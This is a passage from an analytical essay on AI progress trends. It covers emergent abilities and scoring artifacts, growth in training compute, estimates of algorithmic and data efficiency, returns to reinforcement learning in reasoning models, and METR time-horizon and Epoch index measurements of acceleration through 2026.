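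A ten-step task shows how this works. Let p be the chance of getting one step right, and L = −ln p the loss per step. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is p¹⁰, or e^(−10L). Suppose L starts at 0.8 and halves each time compute grows tenfold:

| Compute | Accuracy per step | Whole task right | −ln of the task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.03% | 8 |
| 10 | 67% | 1.8% | 4 |
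| 100 | 82% | 13.5% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 61% | ½ |
| 100,000 | 98% | 78% | ¼ |

Accuracy per step improves most at the start, while the task score hardly changes. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would probably score zero. If a developer trained only the models in the first, second and fifth rows, the score would seem to jump from 2% to 61%. Real model families can have similar gaps. Of the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest.

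"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) argued that apparent jumps in ability can come from how answers are scored, and tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. Performance improved smoothly with model size when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of as right or wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's predicted probabilities.

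Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that loss improved on six of their emergent tasks even while the scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this doesn't explain why a score rises sharply when it does, or let anyone predict when it will. The scoring argument also doesn't cover every case, since *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found turning points on MMLU under the Brier score too.

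Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a different source of sudden jumps in performance. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks differed only in size and random starting values. At many sizes, they fell into two distinct groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained one network per size, as developers of large models usually do, could easily see a sudden jump where the odds of success had changed only slightly.

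The two groups remained when the team used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. The team also took 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter language model, reset the final layers of each, and retrained them on news articles mixed with some MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned the multiple-choice answer format, while others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. Every copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format. For skills like these, the jump in a single model is real, although its probability changes smoothly. Nobody has repeated the experiment with large models trained from scratch, because it would cost too much.

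Benchmark scores may still be predictable once they have begun to rise. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the accuracy Q on twelve benchmarks with

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero. The last column of the ten-step table follows the same formula, with α ≈ 0.3. It gives an S-shaped curve for accuracy, and it predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within two percentage points on average.

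However, Krajewski and colleagues left out of the fit any model that scored within five points of chance, because those results were too noisy. The formula therefore works for abilities that have already appeared, but it gives little help with scores that are still flat, which are harder to forecast. In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

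The same problem affects estimates of trend breaks. Winograd scores stayed near 50% for years, but programs may have been improving in ways that a test with two answer choices per question couldn't measure. Part of the 30-year jump could be earlier progress that hadn't shown up in the scores.

### The sensory-data hypothesis after 2018

Constantin had speculated that deep learning works best on images and sound rather than symbols. The jump in language performance is strong evidence against this. MMLU and MATH are far removed from sensory data, yet results on both far exceeded the forecasts in Steinhardt's first round. Of the two vision benchmarks, results on one only slightly exceeded the forecast, and results on the other fell short.

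Results on images and speech improved before results on language. The shortage of labelled examples in language explains this order better than the type of data does, because scores rose on many language tasks at once when pretraining let models learn from ordinary, unlabelled text.

Constantin's related doubt, that networks might recognise patterns without grasping principles, lasted longer. When the best systems passed the human average on GLUE in 2019, they still did far worse than people on a diagnostic set of sentences that test logic and grammar. Wang and colleagues report that the models' answers had a correlation of 0.42 with the right answers, compared with 0.80 for people, and that on some constructions the models did no better than chance. Word associations could still have produced many of the correct answers on the benchmarks of that period, but they are a much less plausible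 explanation for solving contest mathematics problems, which need several correct steps in a row.

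## How much came from compute, and how much from algorithms and data

In 2017, Constantin raised the possibility that extra processing power alone explained deep learning's jumps in performance. Researchers have since estimated how fast training compute grew and how much less compute newer methods need to get the same result. Separating the contributions of compute and methods is hard because how much a better method helps can depend on how much compute it runs on.

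### The growth of training compute

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the training compute of leading systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times more compute to train than AlexNet. Some of this growth came from better chips, but most came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A later addendum from OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and gave a doubling time of about two years before 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

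The 3.4-month figure rests on about 15 systems. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covers more than 120 and gives a doubling time of about 20 months before 2010 (range 17 to 29) and about six months afterwards (range 4 to 9). Growth sped up around 2010, but the amount of compute did not suddenly jump. Epoch AI now estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. According to its *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled only every nine months since 2024. If both rates continue, the largest training runs will need a growing share of the world's chips.

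Compute grows 8-fold in five years at the pre-2010 rate of doubling every 20 months, and about 1,000-fold at the later rate of doubling every 6 months. If errors follow a power law in compute and the exponent stays the same, the log of the error should fall 20/6, or about 3.3, times as fast after 2010 as before.

Between 2012 and 2015, the winners of the ImageNet contest halved their errors every 16 months, nearly six times as fast as between 2010 and 2011. According to Epoch AI's figures, faster growth in compute explains only part of this speedup. OpenAI's figures show compute growth speeding up sevenfold, which would explain all of it. Neither set of figures describes the contest entries, and the earlier pace comes from just two contests, so this comparison can't settle how much of the progress came from compute.

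### Matching AlexNet with less compute

A more direct approach is to measure how much compute each new method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They retrained well-known networks from published code and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed to match AlexNet.

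The best network of 2019, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. Together these account for the 44-fold saving, which means the required compute halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper over the period. In translation, a transformer from 2017 matched a 2014 network with 61 times less compute, so the required compute halved every six months.

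The result for images is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured reduction in training compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

Growth in effective compute is the growth in compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. For the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a log scale, growth in compute accounts for about four-fifths of that increase. Grace's rough 2013 estimate for older fields gave algorithms a larger share, between a third and a half.

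However, the 44-fold figure leaves out AlexNet's improvement over earlier methods, because the measurement starts only once some system has reached the target. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the first system to reach a new level often saves far more compute than its successors do. They guessed that DeepMind's early Atari method could have needed at least 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well. This is a serious gap for anyone studying trend breaks, because the measurement excludes the break itself.

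### Statistical estimates for images and language

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to published ImageNet results instead of retraining networks. In the formula, accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training images and the year. They treated the effect of the year as the effect of better methods, and used the formula to calculate how much extra compute would have had the same effect.

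Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) similarly analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from Hoffmann's formula for loss and assumed that each parameter and each token became more effective at a steady exponential rate.

| Study | Task | Required compute halves every | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, at AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months | None given |
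| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | 9 months | 4 to 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 8 months | 5 to 14 months |

Erdil and Besiroglu thought Hernandez and Brown had found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. In their own formula, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, counting only the model's first guess, to 0.7 months at 88%. But AlexNet's accuracy is about 63% on this measure, and the formula still gives a halving time of less than eight months there, so the choice of target can't explain most of the difference. They also mentioned faster software libraries, which a count of operations leaves out.

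Both teams used Shapley values to divide the credit for an improvement. They changed the year, the compute and the data one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the effect of each change. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the 2015 ImageNet winner, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 65% of the improvement to better methods and 35% to compute. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-e, a much larger and later network, they attributed 34% to methods, 41% to compute and 25% to data.

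For language, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more text, and 5–40% to algorithms. Their trend, extended over 2014 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. The efficiency estimate is very uncertain. Over those nine years, the gain would be about 190-fold if the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 14.3 months, and 17 million-fold if it halved every 4.5 months. Ho's team warned that no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

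Parker Whitfill raised a more basic problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Published models differ in their developers' skill as well as in size and date, which can distort a fit that compares them. The exponent for the amount of text is about 0.04 in Ho's data, but much higher in controlled experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, such as 0.366 in Hoffmann's corrected formula. If more text helps more than Ho's fit implies, part of the progress that the fit attributes to the passage of time came from more text. Whitfill's first estimate is that Ho's rate is about nine times too fast. If that applied to compute as a whole, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

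Anson Ho called this criticism potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He still thinks the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year. His best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

Agreement between published rates of algorithmic progress is weaker evidence for those rates than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with halving times of six to eight months and points out that two are for the compute needed to train a model, while the third is for the compute needed to run one. Training compute and running compute can fall for quite different reasons.

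### Methods that need scale

The studies so far mostly treat a better method as a fixed multiplier, so one worth twice the compute in a small experiment is worth twice the compute in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind Ho's 22,000-fold gain and found that this assumption fails for the most important one.

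They first took a small transformer and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern parts each saved less than half the compute. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that was standard before it. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so estimating progress by combining the savings from individual innovations exaggerates it.

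The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The loss above the floor fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is training compute. Replacing several parts of the transformer with older versions barely changed its exponent. Hestness had found that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper. Most of the changes Gundlach tested fit that pattern, but switching from LSTMs to transformers did make the curve steeper.

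Differences in slope between methods affect how much of an improvement is credited to compute. Suppose an old method and a new one both have a loss 8 above the floor with one unit of compute. The old method halves this excess with each hundredfold increase in compute, and the new one with each tenfold increase.

| Compute | Loss with old method | Loss with new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
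| 10 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.5 |

The share of an improvement credited to compute can depend on the order in which the changes are made. For example, a developer moves from an old method with one unit of compute to a new method with 100, and the loss falls from 8 to 2. If the developer adds the compute first, the loss falls from 8 to 4, and the new method then lowers it to 2. Each change halves the loss, so compute and method get equal credit. If the developer switches methods first, the loss stays at 8 until the extra compute lowers it to 2, so compute gets all the credit.

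Both accounts are correct. The second halving needs both the new method and the extra compute, so no measurement can assign it to one of them. A Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the method a quarter of the credit, but this is only a convention for dividing credit and does not show what would have happened without the method.

The size of the efficiency gain depends on the loss at which the two methods are compared. For example, if the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a loss of 4 and the new one needs 10, the gain is tenfold. But if the old method needs 10,000 units to reach a loss of 2 and the new one needs 100, the gain at that loss is a hundredfold.

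The same thing happens with Gundlach's fitted curves. Moving from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations to a transformer trained with 10²² lowers the loss above the floor from 3.36 to 0.78. Measured by the logarithm of that loss, the switch to transformers accounts for 12% of the improvement if it comes before the increase in compute and 37% if it comes after. A transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10²² operations using about 1/340 of the compute, but an LSTM would need over 3,000 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²².

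Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, Hoffmann's better balance between model size and amount of training text a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. At 10¹⁶ operations, progress over the same period could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would bring. Developers with small budgets have therefore gained much less from better algorithms than large companies.

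The large figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The biggest LSTMs in the experiment used about 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/100,000 of what the models of 2023 used. If we keep the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations but widen or narrow the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, since few researchers have tried to scale them. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is much more reliable than any estimate of how large that advantage was in 2023.

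Some of the gains that Gundlach treated as fixed may depend on scale too. A mixture-of-experts model runs only part of its network for each token, and Gundlach counted this as a twofold saving at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. The saving is 7-fold at 10²² operations in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

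Steeper curves can also make one old invention look like continuing algorithmic progress. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more and more compute. Its efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, by Gundlach's estimate, while its gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

Algorithms would not necessarily have improved slowly if compute had stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have put the same effort into methods that work well at that scale, but past results can't show how much they would have found.

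### Better data or better models

"Algorithmic progress" in these studies usually includes better training data. Ho and colleagues couldn't tell whether newer models needed less text because they learned more from it or because the text was better. Beren Millidge argued for the second explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he thought changes to the networks had begun to matter more.

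Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested algorithms and data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest text collection consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the latest are much larger and were filtered by their developers with trained classifiers. Patel and Han then trained models using many combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per model.

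With 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since the sum of a separate effect for each recipe and each data collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives a total of about 44-fold in six years, which means the compute needed for the same score halved every 13 months. This is slower than Ho's rate, but Patel and Han compared only transformers, so the total leaves out the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers.

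They measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text. This probably makes the contribution of data look larger, since developers often choose filters by checking which text raises benchmark scores, and some of that gain may not carry over to other tasks. Gundlach, whose work concerns loss, put the gain from better data at threefold or less and considered that estimate very uncertain.

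Patel and Han also warned against applying the 12-to-3.7 ratio to the largest models, where filtering could stop helping. A small model can store little, so the quality of each document matters a great deal, while a larger model can learn from much more text and may lose less from the poor parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget would have to train on the same text many times, which makes results worse.

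Better recipes may also become more valuable with scale because they can keep training runs from failing. Very large runs can fail because the numbers inside the network grow out of control or the chips run out of memory, and many changes to model design prevent this. These changes save hardly any compute in a small experiment that would have succeeded anyway, but a large run may be impossible without them. The 3.7-fold figure is therefore a poor measure of how much they contributed to the largest models.

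### The breaks in images, speech and language

Deep learning probably caused much of the faster growth in compute after 2010, so that growth is not a complete alternative to the claim that deep learning broke the earlier trends. More processors had done little to improve systems with hand-designed features, so developers had little reason to buy thousands of processors until networks learned their own features.

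For images, better methods contributed more than compute in the years just after AlexNet. Their 65% share of the progress between AlexNet and ResNet-50 is approximate, because it averages over different orders of counting the contributions, but it makes it unlikely that the rapid progress of 2012 to 2015 came only from more processors. For AlexNet's own jump, there is only a rough and probably low estimate that older methods would have needed 6 to 80 times more compute to match it.

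These efficiency studies don't cover speech recognition, where the best evidence is still the experiment by Seide and colleagues. Switching to a deep network cut errors by a third without requiring more recordings. But they didn't hold compute fixed, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the extra calculation.

Language depended most on scale. Ho's team attributed 21% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to algorithms, and only 7% between that transformer and GPT-3. By Gundlach's curves, though, the older networks would have done much worse with the same compute. An LSTM trained with 10²² operations would only match a transformer trained with about 3×10¹⁹. Someone in 2016 who correctly predicted the growth in compute, but assumed that recurrent networks would use it, would have expected too little progress in language.

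## Reasoning models and the change of pace from 2024

By late 2024, training larger networks on more text seemed to be bringing smaller improvements. In November The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller step up from GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. These reports were consistent with the scaling laws, which predict loss rather than usefulness. Kaplan's formula predicts only 11% less loss for ten times the compute, a difference customers may not notice.

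Developers were already putting compute to two other uses, one of which was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A pretrained model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Most of the problems are mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with automatic tests. Nobody has to write out solutions, because training needs only the result of each check, as AlphaGo Zero needed only the result of each game.

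Models also began to reason for longer at inference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing 10,000 tokens before answering takes roughly 100 times as much compute as writing 100. Reinforcement learning makes the extra tokens more useful, because the model learns to check its work and to try another approach when one fails. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

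### Returns in OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) charts o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for US high-school students, against training compute and against inference compute. Accuracy rises smoothly in both charts, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so the steady climb means logarithmic returns, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out.

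Toby Ord, who had described poor returns to pretraining as a "scaling paradox", estimated the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He used the o1 chart and a later one from the launch of o3, its successor. The last column of this table converts accuracy into the odds of solving a problem, as Elo does for winning a game:

| Compute that increased | Increase | Accuracy | Points per doubling | Exponent for odds |
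|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 5.0 | 0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 4.7 | 0.33 |
| Inference, Ord's rule of thumb | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 9.0 | 0.60 |

The exponent for inference is close to the one for extra search in chess and Go programs. The exponent for reinforcement learning is about half as large, so Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one company's charts of one exam.

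Ord also argues that reinforcement learning has worse returns than pretraining, assuming that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same improvement, matching that pretraining would take a million times more reinforcement learning. The result depends heavily on the assumed exchange rate. In Hex, where Jones found that ten times more training replaced fifteen times more search, the same calculation gives about 50,000 times more.

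Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured the returns to reinforcement learning directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the success rate R on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is compute, R₀ the starting success rate, A the ceiling, M the compute at which the model is halfway there, and B the steepness. If R₀ is 0 and A is 1, this is exactly a power law in the odds of success with exponent B. Curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted its later results well, including those of one run that lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Many details of the training method changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling itself.

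A ceiling below 100% makes the long-run returns worse than Ord's straight lines suggest. It also gives his critics a reply, because each curve describes only one training method, and developers don't have to make an inefficient method a million times larger if they can find a better one. Critics can also reply that shallow returns matter little while the compute is cheap. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning started from a very low base, which made huge increases affordable, but he claims that such increases will soon become impractical, leaving developers to rely on longer and more expensive reasoning.

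Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* similarly concludes that once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, the compute spent on it can grow no faster than the total, which grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. The increase from o1 to o3 was about tenfold, and OpenAI released the two models four months apart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon

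Any one benchmark covers too narrow a range of ability to show a change of pace over several years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is

σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α_b is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and one that is a unit below it scores 27%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, much as Elo ratings come from game results. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

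METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the successful times for each task. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

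A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the 50% success rate describes tasks of that length as a group, not each task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

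### How much progress sped up

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. In the scores published with the analysis, the record rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 in December 2023, about 8 points a year, and then to 154 in December 2025, or 14 points a year.

The size of the acceleration depends on where the earlier trend begins. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and the record had reached only 127 by April 2024. If the trend starts at GPT-4, the earlier rate is less than 1.5 points a year and the acceleration is about twelvefold. But that rate is unreliable, because the gain is much smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, which ranges from 115 to 133.

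Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models best fitted three of Epoch AI's four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. For any single measure, some curves that bend steadily upward fitted almost as well. These curves would lead to a different forecast, because they imply that progress will keep speeding up rather than that it sped up once.

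The measure that showed no break was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for these conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break.

METR's estimates of how fast the time horizon doubles have changed too:

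| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024, as estimated in August 2025 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 2024 and 2025, revised | About 4 months | 8 times |
| Recent models, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first three figures come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt had thought large increases in reinforcement learning might bring a much bigger jump, but by August 2025 they hadn't. METR then added longer tasks and re-estimated 14 models in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which made the recent trend look steeper. The new estimates for individual models mostly stayed within their earlier uncertainty ranges.

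The latest figure comes from The Information, which reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (cited in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, 20 points above the record of a year earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. By then, neither measure had shown the slowdown that Ord's argument implies, although reinforcement learning may not explain all of the progress.

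The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest professionals attempted the hardest tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

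Long horizons are especially uncertain because few tasks are long enough to test them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it added longer tasks in November 2026. The accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that AI's ability to help with AI research was growing quickly but had become harder to test.

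### Whether the tests created the break

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that neither scale has a natural unit. On the index, the assumed S-shaped curve determines how much capability a given rise in score represents, and other curves could fit the scores just as well. Hours look more natural, but Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that minor update brought more progress than the whole previous history of AI.

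Lewis also suggests that the tests may have produced the 2024 break. Joining two different tests can create a sudden change in slope, which smoothly stretching a scale cannot. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's original tasks have a similar join between very short software actions and longer projects. A project needs many steps to go right, so a small gain in reliability per step changes the success rate a lot. Steady progress could therefore seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Since the index and the time horizon could both show a break because of how their tests were joined, the two breaks don't necessarily confirm each other.

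Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes it hard to date a break in 2024, when leading models' horizons were still within the two-to-30-minute range. The small change in difficulty across that range can't explain the pace since then, because the best horizon had already reached about 50 minutes by March 2025.

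### One speed-up per company

In a late 2026 comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues instead that the acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. In his account, Anthropic's models improved at their earlier pace until late 2025, then about twice as fast, a speed-up similar to OpenAI's. If so, each company had a single speed-up, perhaps when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale.

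Epoch AI's published scores are consistent with the first half of this account:

| Company | Until mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2) | 4.5 points a year | 15 points a year |
| Anthropic (Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5) | 11.5 points a year | 14 points a year |

These rates use only three models from each company, and OpenAI's earlier rate is especially sensitive to the choice of first model. Starting two months earlier, with InstructGPT, would raise it from 4.5 points a year to 10. Still, the difference between the companies counts against Lewis's explanation. Anthropic's models passed through the same range of scores on the same benchmarks, so a fault in the scale should have bent their trend as well.

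Anthropic's later speed-up could be a sign that AI is accelerating its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considered this possibility with access to internal data. According to press reports, it found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at the company by a factor of two. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

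The public evidence fits more than one explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index scores with different trend lines. One line jumps at the first model in Mythos, Anthropic's largest class of models, and then climbs 1.63 times as fast as before. If this line is right, part of the apparent acceleration is a one-time gain from a larger model. The graph has too few models to separate the effects of size, reinforcement learning and help from AI.

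### Tasks without a checkable answer

The acceleration is best documented in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning needs answers that can be checked this way, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

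Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work. He estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

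These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam inferred the benchmark horizon from scores on Epoch AI's index, which adds another source of error. Some of the tasks people give AI at work may also be impossible. If more than a fifth were impossible at every length, no model could have an 80% horizon, however capable. But METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and has found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

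Time horizons also leave out the cost of using a model for a task. METR examined this cost with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors' estimates imply that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR spent more than $10,000 in all on six AI agents and their experiments. The best agents outperformed people at small budgets, but their progress levelled off, and beyond about $3,000 human labour produced more improvement for the same money. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not.

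METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found them, running it again adds little, even if the first $1,000 was well spent. Returns to inference compute on this problem therefore fall faster than returns to human work, which a pass-or-fail time horizon doesn't capture.

### More compute or better returns

The training compute of leading models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, so a general increase in compute doesn't explain the change of pace. Reinforcement learning compute grew much faster. At the rate in OpenAI's charts, the tenfold increase between o1 and o3 would have added about 15 points on AIME in four months, while fourfold growth a year would add only 9 points a year. Progress could therefore speed up sharply even though each doubling of reinforcement learning compute added no more points than the one before.

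Whether returns to compute improved depends on which compute we count. Reinforcement learning at first added little to the compute used for pretraining, so models improved much more per unit of total training compute. On the index, o1 scored 142 in December 2024. GPT-4.5 (code-named Orion) scored 137 two months later, despite its much larger pretraining run. However, o1 also used more compute per answer, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

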